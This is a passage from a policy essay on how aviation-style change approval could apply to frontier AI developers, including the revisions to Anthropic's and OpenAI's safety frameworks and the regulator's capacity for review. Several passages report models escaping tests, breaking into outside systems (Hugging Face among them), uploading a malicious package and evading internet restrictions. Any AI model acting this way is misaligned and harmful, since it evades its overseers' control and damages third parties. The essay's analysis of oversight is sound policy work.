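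A list does not depend on how optimistic the developer is, and outsiders can check whether the developer followed it. But it would cover many harmless models with new names, and a developer could avoid part of it by keeping a model's old name. A threshold is just as easy to check, but it misses effects that nobody measures and gives companies a reason to keep their changes under it.

EASA combines these tests. It starts from the effect of a change, adds examples that normally count as major, and uses numbers where it can measure the result reliably, as with noise. An AI regulator could do the same and treat an update as significant if it was significant under any of the tests. The bug fix in the earlier example would not be significant under any of them, but the web browser would be significant under at least the list.

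The combination would still have missed the problem with the GPT-4o update, which was on no list and which no test measured. OpenAI's own testers were uneasy about the update, and acting on their doubts might have caught the problem. Rules could require developers to record such doubts and to treat an update as significant until they have resolved them. EASA's guidance already treats doubt as a reason to consult the regulator. Officials also need the power to overrule a company's classification, as CASA did when it reclassified an operator's new management post. They can use that power only if they see the changes that the company has called minor.

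## Whether a developer may weaken its own safety framework

A safety framework determines how the developer tests changes to its models and which safeguards it needs before a release, so weakening the framework makes every later decision about the models easier. An airline's safety policy has a similar role, and under ORO.GEN.130 a European airline needs its regulator's approval to change that policy or its lines of accountability. A developer that follows the Code approves a new version of its framework itself and gives the AI Office access to it within five business days. Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their frameworks, and outsiders have disagreed about how much weaker the new versions are.

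### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

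Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without that pledge. It also changed much else:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable | Anthropic promises to delay a model only in two situations, which depend on its competitors |
| Theft of model weights | Anthropic would protect its more capable future models against theft by governments | Anthropic recommends this to the whole industry but does not promise it |
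| Models that automate AI research | Once a model could do an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | One higher threshold, at which Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | An assessment of overall risk every three to six months, covering all public models and some internal ones |
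| Goals | Broad standards for future models | A public roadmap of detailed goals, which are not binding |

Both situations in the first row concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of past AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the catastrophic risks. Neither promise applies if a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind.

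Anthropic had that last case in mind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the risk to society depends on all developers together. If Anthropic paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

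Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a motive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic did not correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

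Their own reaction was negative at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

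In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. On 30 November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks. Anthropic's chief executive called the delay a proactive step and not a response to a particular risk. So a company can pause without having promised to, but outsiders could not have relied on it to do so.

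### OpenAI's two revisions

Before April 2025, OpenAI had said that under its Preparedness Framework it would not release a model presenting more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The new version allows it to release a "high risk" model if it has taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The two rules differ less than they seem to, because the old one rated a model after OpenAI had applied its safeguards, so a high-risk model with good enough safeguards could count as medium and be released.

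The provision about competitors was a clearer loosening. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". AiNews lists the conditions:

- OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had actually changed.
- It would disclose the adjustment publicly.
- The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
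- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the industry's.

Fortune took the provision to mean that OpenAI might release even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already done so. The sentence AiNews quotes doesn't mention critical models, but it doesn't set a limit on the adjustment either. OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on specific risks with stronger requirements for reducing them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the new version "clearly better" than the old one, largely because it covered the risk that a model used inside the company might act against its developer's wishes. But ailabwatch found the rules on safeguards too vague to be "much of a commitment".

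OpenAI also removed persuasion from its tracked categories. Its *Preparedness Framework* covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and the company argued that persuasion did not fit this definition. It would deal with political manipulation through its terms of service instead. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi rejected this argument, pointing out that the old "critical" level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest.

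OpenAI changed its practice again in summer 2026, this time making it stricter. In July its agents had broken out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced stronger isolation of the company's research systems. For models above a certain capability, it also required monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools. If staff cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers.

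OpenAI promised to "evolve" its framework to match its new practices. On 28 September, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify them. By 18 November, according to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI therefore tightened its practices months before it had finished rewriting its framework.

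Insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI decide what their companies' safety frameworks say. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the directors. OpenAI wrote a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. Executives such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose updates to it, according to BlockPort's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

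### What four rules would have done

Suppose each rule had been in force at the time and had covered these documents. The results would have been quite different:

| Rule | Anthropic drops its pledge, February 2026 | OpenAI adds its provision on rivals, April 2025 | OpenAI extends its monitoring, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European airline rule | Approval, because the safety policy changes | Approval, for the same reason | Probably notice, because only risk management changes |
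| Australian safety test | Depends on the company's own comparison | Depends on the company's own comparison | Notice, because safety improves |
| The Code | Allowed if the new version is still state of the art | Allowed if the new version is still state of the art | Allowed |
| SB 53 | Publication with reasons within 30 days | Publication with reasons within 30 days | Publication, if the framework changes materially |

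Under the airline rule, which looks the strictest, the authority approves a change once the airline complies with the law. No law required Anthropic to promise a pause, so an authority that applied the same standard would have had to approve version 3.0. The rule also requires approval for changes that strengthen oversight. Anthropic made such a change in April 2026, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports. An airline that altered its lines of accountability in this way would have to apply for approval.

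Under the Australian test, Anthropic would have asked whether safety was likely to be at least as good as before. If "before" means the old text, a policy without the pledge is weaker, but if it means what Anthropic would really have done, the difference may be small, since Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. Regulators should compare the texts, because nobody can check what a company would have done, and a company could otherwise drop any promise by arguing that it never meant to keep it.

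The Code requires a framework to be state of the art, which sets a minimum whatever the previous version contained. The term means the forefront of research and governance, beyond ordinary good practice, so a company could not defend a poor framework just by pointing to equally poor ones. But it could drop a promise that few rivals make and still meet the minimum. The Code also limits the damage from a weakened framework by allowing a signatory to go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is a kind of pause pledge, although the developer's own framework defines what is acceptable.

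SB 53 would have made the least difference, since Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day that version took effect and explained its reasons. Publication did have some effect, because readers pointed out two unclear passages and Anthropic rewrote them about five weeks later.

### Approval for loosening only

Another possible rule would let a developer tighten its framework at once and notify the regulator, but require approval to loosen it. The old version would stay in force until the regulator decided.

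The first argument for this rule is that a company under commercial pressure has a reason to loosen its rules and much less reason to tighten them needlessly, so outside scrutiny is more useful for loosening. The second is that delaying a new safeguard is harmful, while delaying a loosened rule mostly costs the company money. If OpenAI had needed approval for its August measures, its models might have gone on training without them. The Australian safety test in aviation is a partial precedent because it also exempts improvements from approval. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for federal law also singled out models with materially weaker safeguards.

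Reviewing framework revisions would be manageable for a regulator. Anthropic revised its policy seven times between September 2023 and May 2026, or about 2.6 times a year. If all 12 companies with frameworks did the same, a regulator that had to review every revision would review about 30 a year, compared with the 120 model changes in the earlier estimate. Reading a revised policy also takes less time than testing a model.

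The regulator would need a standard for approving a weaker framework. It could use the air traffic test, which allows a lasting drop in safety only if other benefits justify it and the risk stays acceptable. Under that test, Anthropic would have had to show that the benefits of staying competitive outweighed the loss of its pledge, which is as much a political judgement as a technical one.

A regulator would be better placed than Anthropic to decide this, though, because it could look at all the competitors and hold them to the same rule. Anthropic itself wrote in version 3.0 of its framework that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. Williams and Freund add that a company that blames a collective problem should, by its own logic, push harder for regulation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by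 Anthropic's chief executive, has since outlined legislation that includes limits on the speed of development.

### Would companies promise less?

A rule requiring developers to get approval before loosening their safety frameworks would be hardest on the companies that had promised most. Anthropic would have needed permission to drop its pledge, while a competitor that never made one could have carried on without asking anyone. Companies will also think harder before making a promise they cannot easily withdraw.

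Anthropic's conduct suggests that this effect is real. In version 3.0, it divided its plans into a few things it would do regardless of its competitors and a longer list of public goals that it could change. One of those goals was to build an automated system that finds ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outside researchers it pays. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed by 1 January 2027, but it finished in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. If it had needed to apply to a regulator when it missed a goal, it might never have published this one.

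As long as OpenAI leaves its stricter monitoring out of its safety framework, it can relax the monitoring without revising the framework. A rule on loosening frameworks would give OpenAI a reason to leave the monitoring out permanently.

Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting goals that a company clearly labels as goals, and by setting a minimum that every framework must meet, so that a company cannot avoid obligations by promising little. The Code already does part of this. Without a strong minimum, I think the objection would succeed, because the rule would protect existing promises but discourage new ones.

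Companies could also write exceptions into the first version of a framework. OpenAI's provision on rivals, for example, would let it loosen its requirements without revising its framework. A regulator would therefore have to examine such provisions when a company adopts them and require notice before the company relies on one.

### Which way does a revision go?

Many revisions loosen some rules and tighten others. Anthropic's seven show how often this happens:

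- Version 2.0 introduced new thresholds and internal checks, but doubled the interval between full assessments from three months to six.
- Version 2.1 added a threshold for weapons development and dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance.
- Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders from the people against whom Anthropic would protect its model weights. Before, it had excluded only those working for a state with exceptional skill.
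- Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause and added the risk reports.
- Version 3.1 clarified how Anthropic measures a model's ability to speed up AI research.
- Version 3.2 gave the trust more power over outside review.
- Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, to match the threat better.

Four of the seven revisions clearly relaxed something, and only version 3.2 was purely a tightening. Officials would have to check technical details to tell whether the other two loosened or tightened the rules. Requiring approval only for loosening would therefore exempt fewer revisions than supporters of such a rule might hope.

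Even a change that clearly loosens a framework can be sensible. Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments because its teams had been rushing to finish them instead of improving the tests, and the last round had still been three days late. If the change had needed a regulator's approval, the regulator might well have agreed, but Anthropic would have had to make its case to somebody able to refuse.

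Independent trackers can help find changes but cannot yet help judge them. ConductAtlas, a commercial service, monitors companies' web pages and rates each change by severity and direction. Its *Change record* (2026) rates a 10 September edit to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework page as low in severity and neutral in direction. That rating is correct, because OpenAI had only removed a loading indicator and reformatted the title. In August, ConductAtlas noticed that OpenAI had replaced the April 2025 framework with newer material in the featured resources on its safety page. Neither entry concerned the text of the framework itself, which OpenAI publishes as a separate file.

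Williams and Freund changed their overall view of version 3.0 on closer reading, so a regulator should not expect to score a whole revision reliably. It could review each clause separately instead. Any clause that removes a safeguard, raises a threshold, adds an exception or takes away somebody's right to object would need approval, as would any clause that might either strengthen or weaken the framework. Improvements in the same revision could take effect immediately. The company could still argue to the regulator that more openness makes up for a weaker promise.

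### Voluntary promises

Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary, and no regulator approved the first version. The company can fairly object that it should not need permission to withdraw a promise no law required.

SB 53 and the Code now require frameworks, but the companies have responded by writing separate documents for their legal duties. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, according to Williams and Freund, and keeps the Responsible Scaling Policy apart from it. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework still contains practices that go beyond the law. If an approval rule covered only the legal document, dropping the pledge to pause might not have needed approval.

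The separation also shows that a legal minimum can keep a developer assessing a risk it has dropped from its own framework. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its voluntary framework in 2025, but in 2026 it included "harmful manipulation" as a risk category in the document it wrote for regulators, because the Code requires signatories to assess it.

Extending the approval requirement to voluntary documents would be a mistake, because a company could avoid it by withdrawing the document or by making its promises in blog posts and interviews instead. Some important promises are already outside any framework. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of independent evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, giving them some of the internal resources its researchers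 use, depending on the evaluation. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but considered them weaker than the pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

A better rule would require developers to get approval for loosening the legally required framework, and to publish the old and new wording of everything else they change. The framework would then need enough content to make approval worthwhile, including the conditions under which the developer will stop.

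## Whether review could happen early enough and fast enough

A regulator can review a change carefully but too late, after the developer has finished the next version or the model has caused harm during testing. In 2026, frontier models changed quickly enough, and escaped their developers' control early enough, to make both practical problems.

### How many reviews would overlap

Several American proposals give the reviewer 30 days before a release, including Gottheimer's bill, President Trump's voluntary framework, and the plan for an industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published in July 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary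 at first and later required for release in the United States.

The table shows when a 30-day window would have opened for four models that OpenAI and Anthropic released, or meant to release, around September 2026. Reuters reported the launch of Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

| Model | Release | Window opens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 | Early September | Early August |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 4 August |
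| Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 22 September | 23 August |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved | Between 1 September and 1 October |

In the last week of August, a regulator would have had three of these reviews open at once. The list leaves out the two companies' other models and everything from Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers.

If the estimated 120 significant changes a year arrived evenly and each review took 30 days, about ten reviews would be open on any given day (120 × 30 ÷ 365). If the NSA used the extension in Gottheimer's bill every time, about 20 would be open. A regulator that examined a fifth of the changes, at 30 days each, would have about two open. In practice the load would be uneven, because companies have a reason to answer a rival's launch with one of their own.

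Reviews of the same company's models could also overlap. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra. If a 60-day review of GPT-6 Astra had started on 4 August, it would have ended on 3 October, the month OpenAI planned to release the successor. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the release cycle has become too fast. He suggested that Anthropic hold back its next top models until the end of the year unless a competitor caught up.

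An approval rule would slow releases, so the number of releases made without one overstates how many officials would have to review. A developer that had to wait 30 days for each update would probably combine several updates into one. Officials would have fewer applications to read, but each would be harder to judge. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, went wrong because several changes that looked harmless separately had a bad effect together.

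### How long a review takes

Aviation's published deadlines mostly bind the applicant. The CAA has no time limit for deciding on an airline's application or for finishing an air traffic review.

A difficult case can last much longer than a month. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020, about 20 months later. That time includes Boeing's redesign as well as the FAA's checks, so it is a poor measure of how fast officials work. A long wait can still be safe if the faulty product is out of use in the meantime, as the MAX was.

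A regulator that repeated an AI developer's tests would need the Code's 20 business days for most evaluations, leaving about two days of a 30-day window to write up the results and decide. Officials who only checked the developer's reasoning would need less time, unless they doubted a result and had to test it themselves.

A thorough outside assessment takes longer still. Apollo Research, one of the four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November, will have a team of six working inside the company for four months, according to thezvi. The team will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. That is two person-years of work on one kind of risk at one developer. A review of a single update could be much narrower, but the example suggests that 30 days is long enough to check an argument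 and too short to investigate a model from scratch.

Government testers have no guaranteed minimum testing time. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Britain's AI Security Institute had no testing time before the release of Mythos 5.1.

The AI Office also moved slowly in its first months of enforcement compared with a 30-day window. About 74 days passed between its first formal requests for information and the Commission's further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, although a broad inquiry takes longer than a review of one file.

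Anthropic has shown that a developer can bear a delay of about this length, since it postponed its next model's early training from November to January, which is longer than 30 days. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where only a few months separate the leading American companies. Each company would lose less ground under a 30-day wait imposed on all of them than by pausing alone. But Anthropic's delay applies to a single model, while a rule on changes would impose the wait again with every significant update.

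### The AI Office's staff

The AI Office would struggle with a large number of reviews. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report from August, says the whole office has about 145 staff. It cites an AI researcher's estimate that about 35 of them supervise the most capable models, and adds that the task will probably require more than 150. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit.

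Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The evaluation unit would have had about 74 staff if all of them had joined it, but the New York Times counted only about 40 in the AI safety unit in late September. The recruits had either not started yet or gone to other parts of the office. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* attributes the hiring difficulties to low pay, slow procedures and pressure to hire from all the member states.

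By October 2026 the lack of resources had become a political issue. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Uuk (2026) reports the New York Times's finding that staffing and budget constraints have hampered enforcement of the Act. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast developments.

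Eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 staff by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The site expects that until then the office will mostly react to complaints instead of checking companies systematically. An authority that works this way can run a notice system, though not a good one, but it cannot run an approval system because officials would have to answer every application, even when nobody has complained.

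The table converts the earlier workload estimates into staff, assuming review teams of six, the size of Apollo's, and 220 working days a year.

| Arrangement | Teams needed | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten companies, all 120 changes reviewed | 11 | 66 |
| Ten companies, half reviewed | 6 | 36 |
| Ten companies, a fifth reviewed | 3 | 18 |
| Five companies, a fifth of 60 changes reviewed | 1 to 2 | About 8 |

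Reviewing half of the changes would occupy the entire evaluation unit, which also has to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and investigate breaches. The unit could handle the workload in the last row. That option fits the advice of Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French research organisation, who wants regulators to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

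An open letter to EU leaders in November asked for the EU to have the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves, for instance on computing power and test results, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on those declarations. The signatories include the computer scientist Stuart Russell (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Spot checks of this kind take much less work than full reviews and would make notices more reliable.

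The United States has less to build on. The government's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story on HeadTopics. It has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Officials there have also been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear political influence over the centre's findings. Gottheimer would give reviews to the NSA instead.

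Industry money could pay for more reviewers. CASA already charges Australian operators for approving significant changes, and Hassabis's proposed standards body would rely on industry funding. Such funding reminds both the Council on Foreign Relations and Lorica of the credit rating agencies, which are paid by the issuers they rate. Fees paid to a public authority under a fixed scale create less of a conflict of interest, because the company cannot choose a different reviewer.

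### Urgent repairs

Defenders of notice point out that prior approval can delay urgent repairs. Aviation's rules for such cases relax the timing of the check but still require it.

A British airline reports an unforeseen change as soon as it can, and the UK CAA still checks whether the airline complies. In exceptional circumstances, an air traffic control provider that cannot wait the usual 30 days to apply an amended instruction may contact the CAA's regional office.

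The CAA also has a category for temporary measures. When an air show, a closed taxiway or a planned equipment outage disrupts normal work, the provider issues a temporary operating instruction. The CAA does not treat the instruction as a change to the functional system, because the event imposes it. The provider must still submit the instruction, which lapses after six months at most. The provider may reissue it if it documents its reasons.

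An emergency route for AI developers could have a similar time limit, requiring developers to justify an emergency measure within a fixed period in order to keep it. Six months would be too long for models that developers replace within weeks. Thirty days would match the normal review.

How often developers would need such a route depends on what they do in an emergency. OpenAI dealt with the GPT-4o update by restoring the previous version. Going back to a version the regulator has already accepted should not need approval. A developer can also disable a tool or block a category of requests, which carries little risk because it only takes abilities away. Of these repairs, retraining the model most needs review because it can have side effects.

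The developer can often restore an earlier version or restrict the model immediately while the retrained version waits for review. The faulty version would then not stay in use for the extra month, which weakens the safety argument against requiring approval. The FAA did the same on a larger scale when it grounded the 737 MAX while Boeing worked on the repair. But customers lose a service they may depend on, and some may have no substitute.

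Delay also reduces safety if the model would have helped defenders. Mathur reports that Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that Amodei considers that number representative of what AI is uncovering across the industry. If a more capable model finds more flaws, a month's delay leaves some of them open for a month longer. But attackers would also have to wait for the model, and a regulator could let vetted security teams use it during the review.

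### Harm before release

The Code's strictest duty on changes applies only when a developer puts them on the market. In 2026, though, several models caused trouble outside their companies while their developers were still testing or training them:

- In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face.
- In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three other organisations during tests, as Fortune reported. Mythos 5 also uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.
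- In September, an OpenAI agent slipped through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. This did little damage, but OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models.

California has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's count may change as the case proceeds.

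European officials still talk mainly about what companies put on the market. Virkkunen, quoted by cash.ch, sees a clear danger that competitive pressure will lead companies to release products they have not tested enough. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Keeping the system off the market, however, would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

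A longer review before release could increase this kind of risk, because the developer would keep a finished model inside the company for another month, where employees and automated agents could use it with no regulator involved. The developer would also still have the model if it decided against release. After shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI still hopes to train the same base model further and build later versions from it.

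When a change such as long-haul flying needs approval, the airline must get it before putting the change into use at all, even internally. Aviation rules also control tests that could affect others. An aircraft without its normal certificate needs special permission for test flights. An air traffic provider must give notice of a trial of new procedures, and the temporary instruction for the trial is subject to the same six-month limit.

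Where a test takes place matters as much as its purpose. Pilots can practise anything in a simulator without telling the authority, because nobody outside can get hurt. Testing a model on a computer with no outside connection would be similar if the isolation were reliable, but the July incidents showed that it was not. A model with internet access is already in the equivalent of shared airspace, even if its developer calls the exercise a test.

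### Reviewing training and internal use

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees using the model for practical work) and external deployment. A regulator could review the model at each stage. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), deployment covers both release to certain users and use on certain real-world tasks, so an employee who lets a new model edit the company's software would be deploying it.

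OpenAI's own legal framework is narrower. According to OpenAI, it covers models the company has deployed externally, and covers internal use only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight. The Act's duty to assess risks throughout a model's life may go further, but that is uncertain because of the dispute over whether the Act applies during testing.

Reviews at these earlier stages usually rely on a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The air traffic provider's safety argument is one example. Because the argument holds only for its context, moving a model from an isolated computer to the company's internal network would require a new one.

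In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

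The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn explains how the guidelines would work. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the safety case has to cover the model's alignment training, its containment and the monitoring of its behaviour. The process then runs as follows:

1. Another member of the team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
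2. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
3. During the run, training stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.
4. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the runs affected.

Under these guidelines, OpenAI approves a training run rather than each version of the model, because a model changes constantly during training and approving every version would be impossible. The safety case sets the conditions under which the model may change, much as the CAA approves an airline's method for calculating minimum altitudes and lets the dispatchers apply it. The fourth step is stricter than most aviation rules on changes because it reopens the case when OpenAI learns something new, even if nobody has changed anything.

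Other proposals define the relevant change differently:

| Proposal or practice | What triggers a review or a wait | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guidelines, September 2026 | Starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement-learning run, or a new problem that undermines the safety case | OpenAI's senior leaders |
| OpenAI's staged reviews, November 2026 | Moving a model from research to internal use, or from there to the public | OpenAI |
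| Anthropic's current practice | Adding a significant algorithmic advance to training, or using a new model to improve future ones | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Starting to train a new frontier model, or deploying one internally | The company assesses the risks, and a regulator can block it |
| OpenAI's proposed shared standards | A model crossing an agreed level of capability | Not settled |

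Gangwar reports that Anthropic's rule on using new models includes a 14-day waiting period. Amodei's proposed law would go furthest, since regulators could block training and internal deployment as well as commercial releases. It would go well beyond the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October. The Future of Life Institute's proposal for testing before systems are "used or deployed" might also cover internal use.

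The last row comes from OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. OpenAI suggests measuring capability mainly by perplexity (how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text), alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor the model. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the proposal builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to agree in advance on how monitoring must improve for each threshold.

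A shared threshold would be harder for one company to interpret in its own favor than its own definition of a significant change. But perplexity measures only the model, so adding a web browser to an existing model would leave its perplexity unchanged and might not involve a training run. Rules on training and internal use can therefore add to rules on releases but cannot replace them.

Early review would be more practical if officials concentrated on the laboratory's safeguards, which change less often than its models. Nobody can test the finished model before a training run, so a reviewer would mostly examine the isolation of the computers, the monitoring and the authority to stop the run. OpenAI, for instance, now believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it tests its system by having its strongest models try to break out. A regulator could approve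 arrangements like these once and require a new application only when the developer wanted to loosen them, for example by reconnecting a training run to the internet, which would mean a handful of decisions per company each year.

The objection is that officials would know less about what they were examining than almost anyone in the company, and that a laboratory's security arrangements are among its most sensitive secrets. Outside assessors working inside the companies could supply some of the knowledge. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that its first assessments will focus on models during training and internal use, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. An assessor who already knows the systems would need much less time to judge a change than an official starting from an application.

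The assessors' access is limited for now. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

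The assessors can publish reports but cannot stop a training run. A regulator with that power and the same access at every company would hold details of all the leading unreleased models. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that a body with such access would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. The regulator would have to protect its systems to a standard that developers are still working towards, judging by Anthropic's account of its 18,000 security issues.
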